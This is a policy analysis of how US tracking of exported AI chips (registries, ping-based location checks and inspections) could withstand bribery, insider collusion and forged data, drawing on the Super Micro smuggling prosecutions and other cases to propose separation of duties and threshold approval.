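# Protecting AI chip tracking against bribery, disloyal insiders and information attacks

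## What chip tracking consists of and what it must withstand

Chip tracking means keeping a record of where advanced AI chips are and who holds them after the manufacturer has sold them. Companies use these chips to train and run large AI models, and American firms such as Nvidia design most of those sold abroad. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries. Smugglers have evaded these restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Diversion occurs when a controlled chip goes to a place or user that its export licence does not allow.

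A chip-tracking regime consists of the records, technical checks, inspections and people meant to detect diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, runs the official part of today's regime, and Nvidia runs a private part. Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether the technology works and what it would cost. But people operate the technology, and a smuggler with enough money or a government's backing can bribe some of them, recruit others and forge the data that the rest look at. How well tracking could withstand these attacks depends on what its parts are and who handles each one.

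### From the factory to the data centre

A hypothetical server with eight AI chips is bound for a data centre in Malaysia. It passes along the chain that Tavenner describes, from chip designer to server manufacturer, distributor, reseller and end user.

A contract manufacturer outside the United States makes the chips to the designer's plans, tests them and gives each a serial number. Recent data-centre chips also carry a secret key that they can later use to prove their identity (attestation). The designer and its contractors keep the records of serial numbers and keys. A server manufacturer then mounts eight chips on boards, installs the boards in a chassis, and records the eight chip numbers against one server number. Most later paperwork concerns servers, so somebody who swaps the boards inside a chassis can make the records wrong about which chips it contains without altering any document.

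The server then changes owners, perhaps twice, and each sale leaves an invoice, some check on the customer and, where the law requires a licence, a file naming the end user. A freight company adds shipping papers and a customs declaration, which normally give type, quantity, value and recipient. The chips have no power during this period, so nobody can query them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that signal-based location checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing. Until somebody plugs the server in, the papers are nearly the only evidence, unless an inspector opens the crate.

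At the data centre, technicians install the server and enter it in the operator's inventory. Location checks can then begin, and an inspector can examine the server in its rack. Some years later the operator resells or scraps the server, and whether anyone else finds out depends largely on the operator. Records of scrapping deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because nobody asks why a chip listed as scrapped has stopped responding to location checks.

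Tavenner notes that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Each one also has an employee who writes the record of it.

### The working parts

A proposed chip registry would join these scattered records in one database that links each chip's identity to its owner, its declared site and its history of transfers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership (CNAS, 2025). According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), companies would have a month to report a change of place or owner that involved a foreign party and more than 100 controlled items, and BIS would store the reports. These items are computers and similar products that contain the chips, so if they are eight-chip servers, a company could transfer 100 of them, containing 800 chips, without reporting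 it.

A location check determines remotely where an installed chip is. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Ping-based location verification (PLV) was the only remote method that passed; GPS, video tours and inventory software failed. PLV times a chip's replies to trusted servers to set an upper limit on its distance from them. Tavenner reports that the researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and that physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than PLV in any of them.

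Nvidia already has a similar product, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the customer installs and manages the program that collects the data, and thought it unlikely to prevent smuggling as long as customers could decline it. Nvidia has since limited that choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status had to enrol by the autumn of 2026, although Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every user. Around the start of December, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying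 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement addresses customers who would decline the software, but it does less to stop those who install it and then tamper with it, because the customer still manages the program.

Inspection is the oldest part of chip tracking, and BIS has inspected all sorts of goods for decades. Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes two forms of BIS's end-use checks: pre-licence checks before a shipment and post-shipment verifications after it. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Export control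 officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. These totals cover every kind of controlled product, and Mondaq does not give a separate figure for AI chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications.

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had been operating with "only 11 export control officers" doing checks overseas, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. An opponent who wanted to corrupt or compromise American inspectors abroad would therefore have few people to target. If there were also 11 officers in fiscal year 2025, each made an average of about 147 checks that year, or nearly three a week. Avellar proposes adding independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no system for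 accrediting them exists.

Finally, BIS also has to decide what an alarm means and act on it. It draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and its own checks, and it can respond with anything from a warning letter (455 in fiscal year 2025) to a seizure (232) or an order denying a company export privileges (29). Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. A location system is meant to produce more leads, so it would add work to the part of the regime with the least spare capacity.

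The administration has asked for money to relieve this. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports a request of $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before, with 1,077 positions in total and 40 more officers abroad. That article puts the enforcement share at $255 million, while Mondaq's article on Kessler's testimony puts it at $301 million. Avellar doubts that even the full sum would close the gap.

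CSET instead recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, track every chip's intended location and report any chip found elsewhere. It also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the PLV servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Having a single reporting body prevents chips from going untracked as they change hands, but it also makes that body the most rewarding one to bribe.

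### The law in December 2026

The newest binding measure is an interim final rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026. It covers renting out chips' computing power as well as selling the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that threshold to the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United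 Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies.

Recipients in the five countries that have an American parent do not need a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review lists the required contents, which do not include serial numbers: the parties and their parents, the destination and end users, the product and its control category, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. If a report told BIS that 4,000 chips of one model went to Thailand in March, an inspector who later found a chip of that model in Shenzhen could not tell from the report whether it was one of the 4,000.

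Much of the rule depends on what companies tell one another. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, and if the data centre refuses to disclose this, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duties fall on anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The firm also questions whether BIS has statutory authority for these requirements, since BIS had backed a bill to grant that authority and the bill has not passed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the text may change.

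The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, covers location tracking itself. It is close to becoming law but is not law yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, and by July it was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed in early December to include the act in the final defence package. At that point the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

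The best guide to the Chip Security Act's content is the committee's version of March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* while disclaiming legal expertise. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted it. By the same deadline, a second rule would require companies to tell BIS when the mechanism fails to provide that verification or shows signs of tampering. A government record of each chip's location and user, in effect a registry, would be optional. If the president signs the bill this month, the first duties could begin as late as December 2027.

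US House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft from July 2025, allowed the tracking mechanism to be an on-site audit, a ping-based check, or a periodic certificate in which an American company declares that it can account for all its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes similar options in the bill of this autumn. A certificate is only as reliable as the staff of the company that signs it, an audit depends on the auditor, and a ping depends on whoever holds the keys and runs the servers. Congress would leave the choice to the Commerce Department, which could apparently choose the certificate.

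There is now less doubt that the industry can comply. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do it, though never in writing. Newsroom America adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence fits Foster's account better than the association's.

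Some researchers also want to use chip tracking to verify an international agreement on AI, still only an idea, under which states would accept on-site inspection of one another's chips. Avellar thinks such an agreement may become necessary as AI systems grow more capable, and sees export controls as a chance to test the methods. Rehman would make the government's record of chips compulsory partly for this reason, and concludes from nuclear inspection that visits must come at random or at very short notice. Inspectors would be in a harder position under an agreement in one respect, because the government they were checking could be the one cheating. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide from the Malaysian police as well as from BIS, but a government that breaks its own agreement commands the police, controls the inspectors' visas and the road to the site, and can pressure everyone who works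 there. American inspectors already depend on their hosts. At the February hearing, lawmakers asked whether China was holding up end-use checks, and David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction.

### The opponent

Security engineers start with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and can do. The attacker here is a government, or a smuggling ring with a government's help, that wants to move hundreds or thousands of chips without anyone noticing in time. It has months to prepare, knows the published rules, and can attack several parts of the tracking regime at once. It will spend a fair part of what the chips are worth to it. It cannot corrupt everybody or break well-made cryptography by calculation, though it can steal a key.

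Some of its agents are outsiders with no authorised access. They set up shell companies, forge invoices, break into computers and rig equipment at the data centre to send false replies. Others are insiders, such as the engineer who loads keys at the factory, the reseller's compliance officer, the auditor, the registry clerk and the BIS analyst. An insider may be responsible for a safeguard that outsiders have to get past, and usually knows what the other safeguards check.

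Insiders help an opponent for different reasons, and the reason affects what will stop them. A bribed clerk weighs the money against the risk, so a higher chance of getting caught can change the decision. An engineer who thinks the export controls are unjust, or who is loyal to another country, may ask for no payment, so there may be no money to trace, and a better salary will not help. Someone whose family the opponent has threatened, unlike the bribed clerk, may badly want a safe way to report it.

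An information attack targets what the monitors know or what the public believes about them. The opponent can steal the inspection schedule, forge location replies, or hide one real alarm among a thousand false ones. It can also publish selectively, for instance by leaking news of a real but unrepresentative mistake just before a legislature votes on the monitors' budget. Flooding monitors with false alarms looks especially easy against an office whose head already says it has more leads than it can follow.

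These methods do the most damage in combination. Suppose smugglers truck 20 servers holding 160 chips out of the Malaysian data centre. The missing chips would normally stop replying to the location check and set off an alarm, but the smugglers have copied the chips' secret keys and left behind a small computer that uses them to reply in the chips' place. Because the computer is where the chips should be, the timing of its replies passes the check. However, chips in different racks used to reply with slightly different delays, and now all 160 replies have the same delay, so the monitoring software opens a query. An honest clerk would send an inspector, who would find the racks empty, but the smugglers have bribed the clerk to write "network maintenance" and close the query.

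Neither the forger nor the clerk could have managed it alone. The forged signal would have led to an inspector's visit if the clerk hadn't intervened, and without the forgery the clerk would have had to explain away 160 silent chips every month, on a list that colleagues could also read. Closing one odd query was a far smaller favour, and it would look like an ordinary mistake if anyone discovered it. Testing each part separately would have missed the danger. An engineer testing the location check would have recorded a success because the software detected the forgery, and a supervisor reviewing the clerk's work would have found one doubtful decision among hundreds of sound ones.

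### What it means to survive

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim of enforcement is to detect and disrupt the large rings. Losing some chips to an attack therefore does not by itself mean that a tracking regime has failed. Judging whether it has survived requires measurable quantities, and three are enough.

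The first is the chance of detection, $D(n,t)$: the probability that the regime detects a diversion of $n$ chips within $t$ months, while the opponent's campaign is going on. If each month's checks have the same independent chance $p$ of a confirmed finding, then

$$D = 1-(1-p)^t.$$

With an illustrative $p$ of 20%, the regime finds the diversion within six months 74% of the time. If bribes and forgeries push $p$ down to 5%, that falls to 26%, and reaching 74% takes 26 months, by which time the smugglers have had much of the use they wanted from the chips. Even the estimate for 5% is too optimistic if the same bribed clerk handles every month's query, because the months are then not independent and waiting longer adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. One candidate for $n$ comes from the November rule. The rule concerns rented computing power rather than smuggled chips, but it shows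 that the government considers the capacity of about 750 H100s large enough to require a licence.

The definition also needs a separate limit on the rate of false accusations. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 honest data centres are checked every month and 0.5% of checks raise a false alarm. That makes 60 false alarms a year, and if investigators clear nine in ten of them, six false accusations remain. An opponent can deliberately raise this number by planting evidence against honest operators until governments and customers stop believing the monitors. More sensitive alarms catch more smugglers but also lead to more accusations against innocent people, so a regime's detection rate alone doesn't show how good it is.

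Recovery time is the period from the day the monitors discover that part of the regime has been working for the other side until the day detection is back above its required level. It includes replacing people and keys, and rechecking every site and record that the compromised person handled. A regime with excellent detection that needs two years to recover from one corrupt official may be worse than a regime with mediocre detection that needs a month.

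A tracking regime survives a sustained campaign against it if its detection rate stays above a stated minimum, its false accusations stay below a stated maximum, and it recovers within a stated time. Setting those limits is a political choice. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use their preferred methods at first and settle on a requirement only after a testing period. The testing period would be a good time to measure all three, provided that the testers include a team with a budget for bribes and permission to commit forgery.

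## What the smuggling cases reveal about insiders

A test team with a budget for bribes could copy several methods that American prosecutors have already described. Their most detailed account concerns three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men conspired to send servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. One has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and awaits trial, and one has never appeared in court, so most of the account is still allegation. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

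### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was its senior vice president of business development. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw resigned all his positions in 2018 after an internal accounting inquiry, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". If the charges are right, the group had someone who could influence approvals inside the manufacturer, someone close to the customer, and someone to do the physical work.

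The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at the Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies Company-1 as a Thai company and the recipient as Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware.

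Company-1 grew fast. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* puts its purchases in the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year at about $99.7 million, which made it the manufacturer's eleventh most profitable customer. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went through it to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025, roughly 22 times the earlier weekly rate. At an illustrative price of $50,000 for a chip and its share of the server, those shipments would have contained about 10,000 chips, some 13 times the November rule's H100 threshold.

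As the orders increased, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage auditors' access, and helped to produce false leases showing enough data-centre space for all the servers. CRN quotes a further allegation that the defendants pressed some compliance staff to authorise shipments and used encrypted messages to draft false answers to the staff's questions.

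In August 2025 the manufacturer audited Company-1's stock. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes correspondence about bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, to stage such displays, and providing them with meals and a shuttle bus. One of Super Micro's compliance auditors was allegedly away from the warehouse, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Liaw's team took photographs to send to the auditor.

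The Commerce Department followed with a post-shipment verification in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed the work. Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment.

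The Justice Department did not explain what first exposed the scheme when it announced the charges. The camera footage is strong evidence of the staging, but investigators could have obtained it before or after they became suspicious. The indictment came on 17 March 2026, only about three months after the Commerce check, so they may already have been building a case when the inspector arrived. Until a trial establishes the order of events, it would be a mistake to treat the visit as simply a failed inspection or as what solved the case.

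Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun on 19 March. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), as did Sun (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*). On 8 October, Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and he will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Whether he has agreed to testify is not public.

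Sun's guilty plea doesn't establish the guilt of Liaw, who still denies the charges. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang remains a fugitive. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), Supermicro says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it has cooperated fully with the government.

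### Several checks, one source of evidence

On paper, Company-1's orders had to get past a fair number of safeguards.

| Check | What the checkers relied on | How the defendants allegedly got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the customer | Documents naming Company-1 as end user | False documents and messages |
| Hold on shipments | Compliance staff's power to refuse | Pressure on staff; holds removed |
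| Check of data-centre capacity | Company-1's leases | False leases |
| Manufacturer's audit, August 2025 | Servers on view at Company-1's storage sites | Replicas |
| Commerce Department check, December 2025 | Servers and serial labels in Company-1's warehouse | Some of the same replicas, with labels moved |

Apart from the hold, every one of these checks depended on evidence that Company-1 supplied or controlled. The intermediary's decision to lie therefore disabled several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Even the government's inspection was not independent, although a different organisation carried it out with different staff. The inspectors examined the same kind of object in the same company's hands, so replicas made for the first audience could be reused for the second. Evidence from a landlord or an electricity supplier would have been harder for Company-1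 to arrange. Switching on a few machines would also have exposed the deception, because the replicas did not work.

The labels matter because a chip registry would also depend on serial numbers, and finding a label doesn't show that the chip is there. If an inspector in Malaysia reads a serial number off a box and the registry lists that number in Malaysia, the two match even if the chip is running in Shenzhen. A more complete registry would not have helped here unless the inspector could also connect the number to a working chip.

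Location checks might have caught the alleged scheme, but Company-1 had a ready excuse for not responding, since its servers were supposedly in storage. A tracking regime could limit how long chips may stay in storage before they must be switched on and respond to a check. A two-month limit would have flagged thousands of chips by midsummer 2025, at the peak of the alleged scheme. The limit would also hurt honest buyers whose buildings are late, so the regime would have to allow extensions, and smugglers would have a reason to bribe whoever approved them.

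The hold on shipments failed for a different reason. The compliance team had spotted a suspicious customer but allegedly lacked the authority to keep refusing a co-founder who sat on the board. The commercial pressure must have been considerable, since a one-week hold on Company-1's orders at the peak rate would have delayed about $170 million of sales. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person can both commit and conceal a violation. Here, it would require that nobody responsible for sales could lift a hold. The drawback is slower delivery to honest customers when compliance staff wrongly suspect them, which careful staff will often do.

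Super Micro's internal review of its exports did not find the alleged scheme either. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes an inquiry in 2024, after the company's outside auditor resigned. A board member reviewed 11 export transactions while the alleged diversion was going on and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. If 5% of the transactions open to review involved Company-1 and the reviewer chose at random (both assumptions are illustrative), the chance that none of the 11 involved Company-1 would be $0.95^{11}$, or about 57%. Even reviewing a Company-1 transaction might not have revealed much, since the papers had allegedly been prepared to look right.

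Staging the fraud took many people, which is encouraging because each was a possible witness. If 100 workers helped and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 63%. The 1% figure is invented, and labourers who move boxes may not know what they are looking at, but rewards for informants could lead more witnesses to come forward.

### Conflicts of interest at the top

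On the prosecutors' account, Liaw was an insider whom the opponent did not need to recruit. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the deception was meant to increase sales and revenue, which was also Liaw's job as head of business development. Liaw held 2.6% of the company's shares, according to Gerut's March article. A buyer who places large orders gives an executive like this a reason to look away without offering a bribe, so an investigator who searches for suspicious payments into private accounts may find none.

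Gerut also reports that Super Micro paid about $983 million over three fiscal years to two Taiwanese companies run by brothers of its chief executive. Super Micro disclosed those payments, so investors and auditors can ask about them. Compliance staff are in a much weaker position when a conflict of interest is undisclosed, and weaker still when it involves the head of the company.

The possibility that a chief executive has a private interest in a customer is the only part of the recent turmoil at Nvidia that matters for the design of controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, a controversy around Huang and an investigation surrounding Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, have drawn attention to a wider network of companies allegedly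 involved in chip transactions. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the weakness in controls exists whether or not Huang did anything wrong. A compliance officer can check a customer against a list of prohibited buyers and ask to see its leases, but has no good way to learn whether the chief executive has a private interest in that customer, and would risk their career by asking.

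Chip designers could require senior executives to declare such interests to a body outside the company, and could bar them from decisions about the customers concerned. This would cost little money but would intrude on executives' privacy, and a dishonest executive could leave something out. The rule would mainly help by making that omission a punishable offence, which is easier to prove than a conspiracy. Executives' financial incentives also matter for CSET's suggestion that chip designers might be the single body that tracks every chip. A designer has the best technical knowledge for the job, but its leaders earn more when more chips are sold.

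An inquiry by a company's own board is only a partial remedy. Super Micro's independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants, and in August 2026 the company announced that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development. However, the finding doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left. Gerut notes that the company released few details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the investigation was.

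Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it had also been investigating Super Micro, as part of an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. It complained of limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials. Mint reports no finding by Singapore against the company.

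### The other prosecutions

Some smugglers seem to have managed without any insider at the manufacturer. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving about $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The company was a shell with almost no assets, and it received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors traced back to China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that it operated from a vacant office suite. Its shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer equipment. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China before law enforcement stopped the rest. Visiting the buyer's office before the first sale would have taken a day and might have prevented all of the smuggling.

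In a related case, prosecutors accused a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The evidence came from an undercover agent who watched the workers at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors also charged an executive of a Virginia company with helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled goods, and with telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. These inspectors worked for the smugglers' side, but the charge is a reminder that an inspection report can be part of the deception.

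The smuggling cases of 2026 have mostly followed familiar routes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them through Thailand. Taiwan indicted nine people in August over the smuggling of Nvidia's B300 chips, after detaining four Super Micro employees for questioning in July. In early October, American prosecutors charged a Californian technology executive with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. These charges are unproven.

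Prosecutors do not allege in any of the cases described here that a government inspector took a bribe. The closest thing is the entertainment that Company-1 allegedly bought for a private compliance auditor. In the prosecutors' account of the December 2025 check, Sun lied to the Commerce officer. Offering an official a bribe is dangerous because an honest one will report it, while a warehouse of replicas may satisfy honest and dishonest inspectors alike. If inspections become good enough to detect the replicas, bribing inspectors will become more attractive.

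### What known cases leave out

It would be easy to conclude that smugglers prefer staging to bribery. The trouble is that only detected schemes reach a court, and some methods are easier to detect than others. Let $b$ be the share of all schemes that rely on a corrupt official, $d_b$ the chance that investigators detect a scheme of that kind, and $d_s$ the chance that they detect any other. The share of corrupt-official schemes among the known cases is then

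$$\frac{b\,d_b}{b\,d_b+(1-b)\,d_s}.$$

An absence of bribery cases is weak evidence that inspectors are honest, because a corrupt official who closes queries probably makes a scheme harder to detect. As an illustration, if 40 of 100 schemes used a corrupt official, and investigators detected 2% of those and 20% of the other 60, only about 6% of the known cases would involve a corrupt official. There would be a 45% chance of seeing no such case at all ($0.98^{40}$). The bias could run the other way if bribed officials often confess.

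The same problem affects estimates of how much smuggling there is. The Super Micro, Houston and October 2026 cases add up to about $3 billion, even counting every server Company-1 bought and every chip the Houston businessman tried to buy. At the illustrative $50,000 per chip, that is about 60,000 chips, or 13% of the estimate of 450,000 that Tavenner cites for 2024 and 2025. Halving the assumed price raises the share to only 27%. So either the estimate is much too high or most smuggled chips have not yet appeared in any of these cases. Researchers cannot tell which from court records and have to use indirect evidence such as trade data.

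In December 2025, Nvidia called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. After the Super Micro indictment, it said that diversion was a losing proposition for buyers, since Nvidia gives no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". Withholding support probably makes a smuggled server less useful, but the buyers behind Company-1 allegedly paid for half a billion dollars' worth in three weeks, which suggests that they were willing to go without support.

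The known cases also over-represent people whom American prosecutors can reach and schemes that leave a paper trail through American companies and banks. They are weaker evidence of what a foreign government might do through its intelligence service. In the Houston case, prosecutors did not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved. The alleged methods at Super Micro were false leases, friendly auditors and a hair dryer, and they were apparently enough to keep servers moving for more than a year. Nobody there is accused of stealing a chip's secret key or breaking into a government database. A state that wanted to do those things would have more money and patience than a company's sales staff, and would know the methods described in the indictment.

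## The chip registry: dividing authority over the records

The United States has no chip registry. If it creates one, a dishonest clerk could hide missing servers by falsifying their records, for example by listing them as scrapped. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly needed a warehouse of replicas to do much the same thing.

Proposals for a registry differ in scope. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2024) asked BIS to register large collections of advanced chips inside the United States, while *OHGOOD* proposes an organisation to record who owns AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating chips at an initial point, such as the factory, and monitoring them from then on. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that combining a registry with location checks would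 make it much harder to fake locations on a large scale. In any of these designs, what a bribe can achieve depends on who can read, write and change the entries.

### The life of an entry

The entries for the hypothetical eight-chip server bound for Malaysia would begin at the factory. An administrator who creates entries alone could leave 100 chips out of a batch of 10,000 and list them as test failures. This may be the most valuable fraud in the registry, because nobody would look for a chip that never had an entry. To prevent it, the contract manufacturer could report how many chips it made, a separate testing company could report how many passed, and the registry could accept the designer's entries only if the numbers matched. Someone independent of all three companies would have to watch the failed chips being destroyed.

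When the server then changes hands, an administrator acting alone could record a sale to a respectable company that never bought anything. A better procedure would have the seller and the buyer each sign the transfer with their own key. One registry officer would compare it with the export licence, a second would enter it, and the software would notify the named buyer directly. A false record of this kind would be hard to sustain, since the real company would receive the notice and object. The procedure does much less against a buyer who is part of the scheme, such as Company-1, which would presumably have signed every transfer.

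Even a bare sales record can help trace chips. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte used serial numbers to do this and has asked the customer to explain. But Gigabyte traced the rack only after somebody found it in Shanghai, and only as far as the first buyer. Malaysia's trade minister, meanwhile, was urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers.

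Corrections need the tightest control. Clerks mistype serial numbers and technicians swap boards, so a registry that nobody could correct would soon be useless. However, a dishonest administrator can use the same function to give a smuggled chip's identity to a broken one, or to move a chip on paper to a site that inspectors have just visited. The registry should therefore keep the old entry and add the correction beside it, with a reason and supporting evidence, and someone other than the requester should have to approve it. Recording a chip as scrapped, changing many entries together and closing a query about a missing chip need the same controls, because each can conceal a diversion that has already happened.

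Reading an entry doesn't change the database, so misuse is easy to overlook. A clerk could sell a list of customers, or warn a smuggler that an investigator has just looked up his servers. The registry could limit each user to the entries their job requires, log every search, and have someone outside the clerk's department review the search logs. It could also require two people for bulk downloads, which are an obvious way to steal registry data.

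### How many officers must agree

Some of these actions are dangerous enough to need more than two people. Threshold approval is a rule that an action needs the consent of at least $k$ of $n$ designated people or keys. Suppose that the opponent has compromised each officer independently with probability $q$. The chance that it controls enough of them to forge an entry is

$$F=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i},$$

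where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ officers from $n$. For a 3-of-5 rule with $q$ at an illustrative 5%, there are ten possible groups of exactly three compromised officers, which contribute $10\times0.05^3\times0.95^2$, or 0.113%. Adding the small chances of four or five gives 0.12%.

Compromised officers can also refuse to sign. They block an action when so many of them refuse that fewer than $k$ honest officers remain. The same 5% assumption gives these results:

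| Rule | Opponent can forge | Opponent can block |
|---|---:|---:|
| One designated officer | 5% | 5% |
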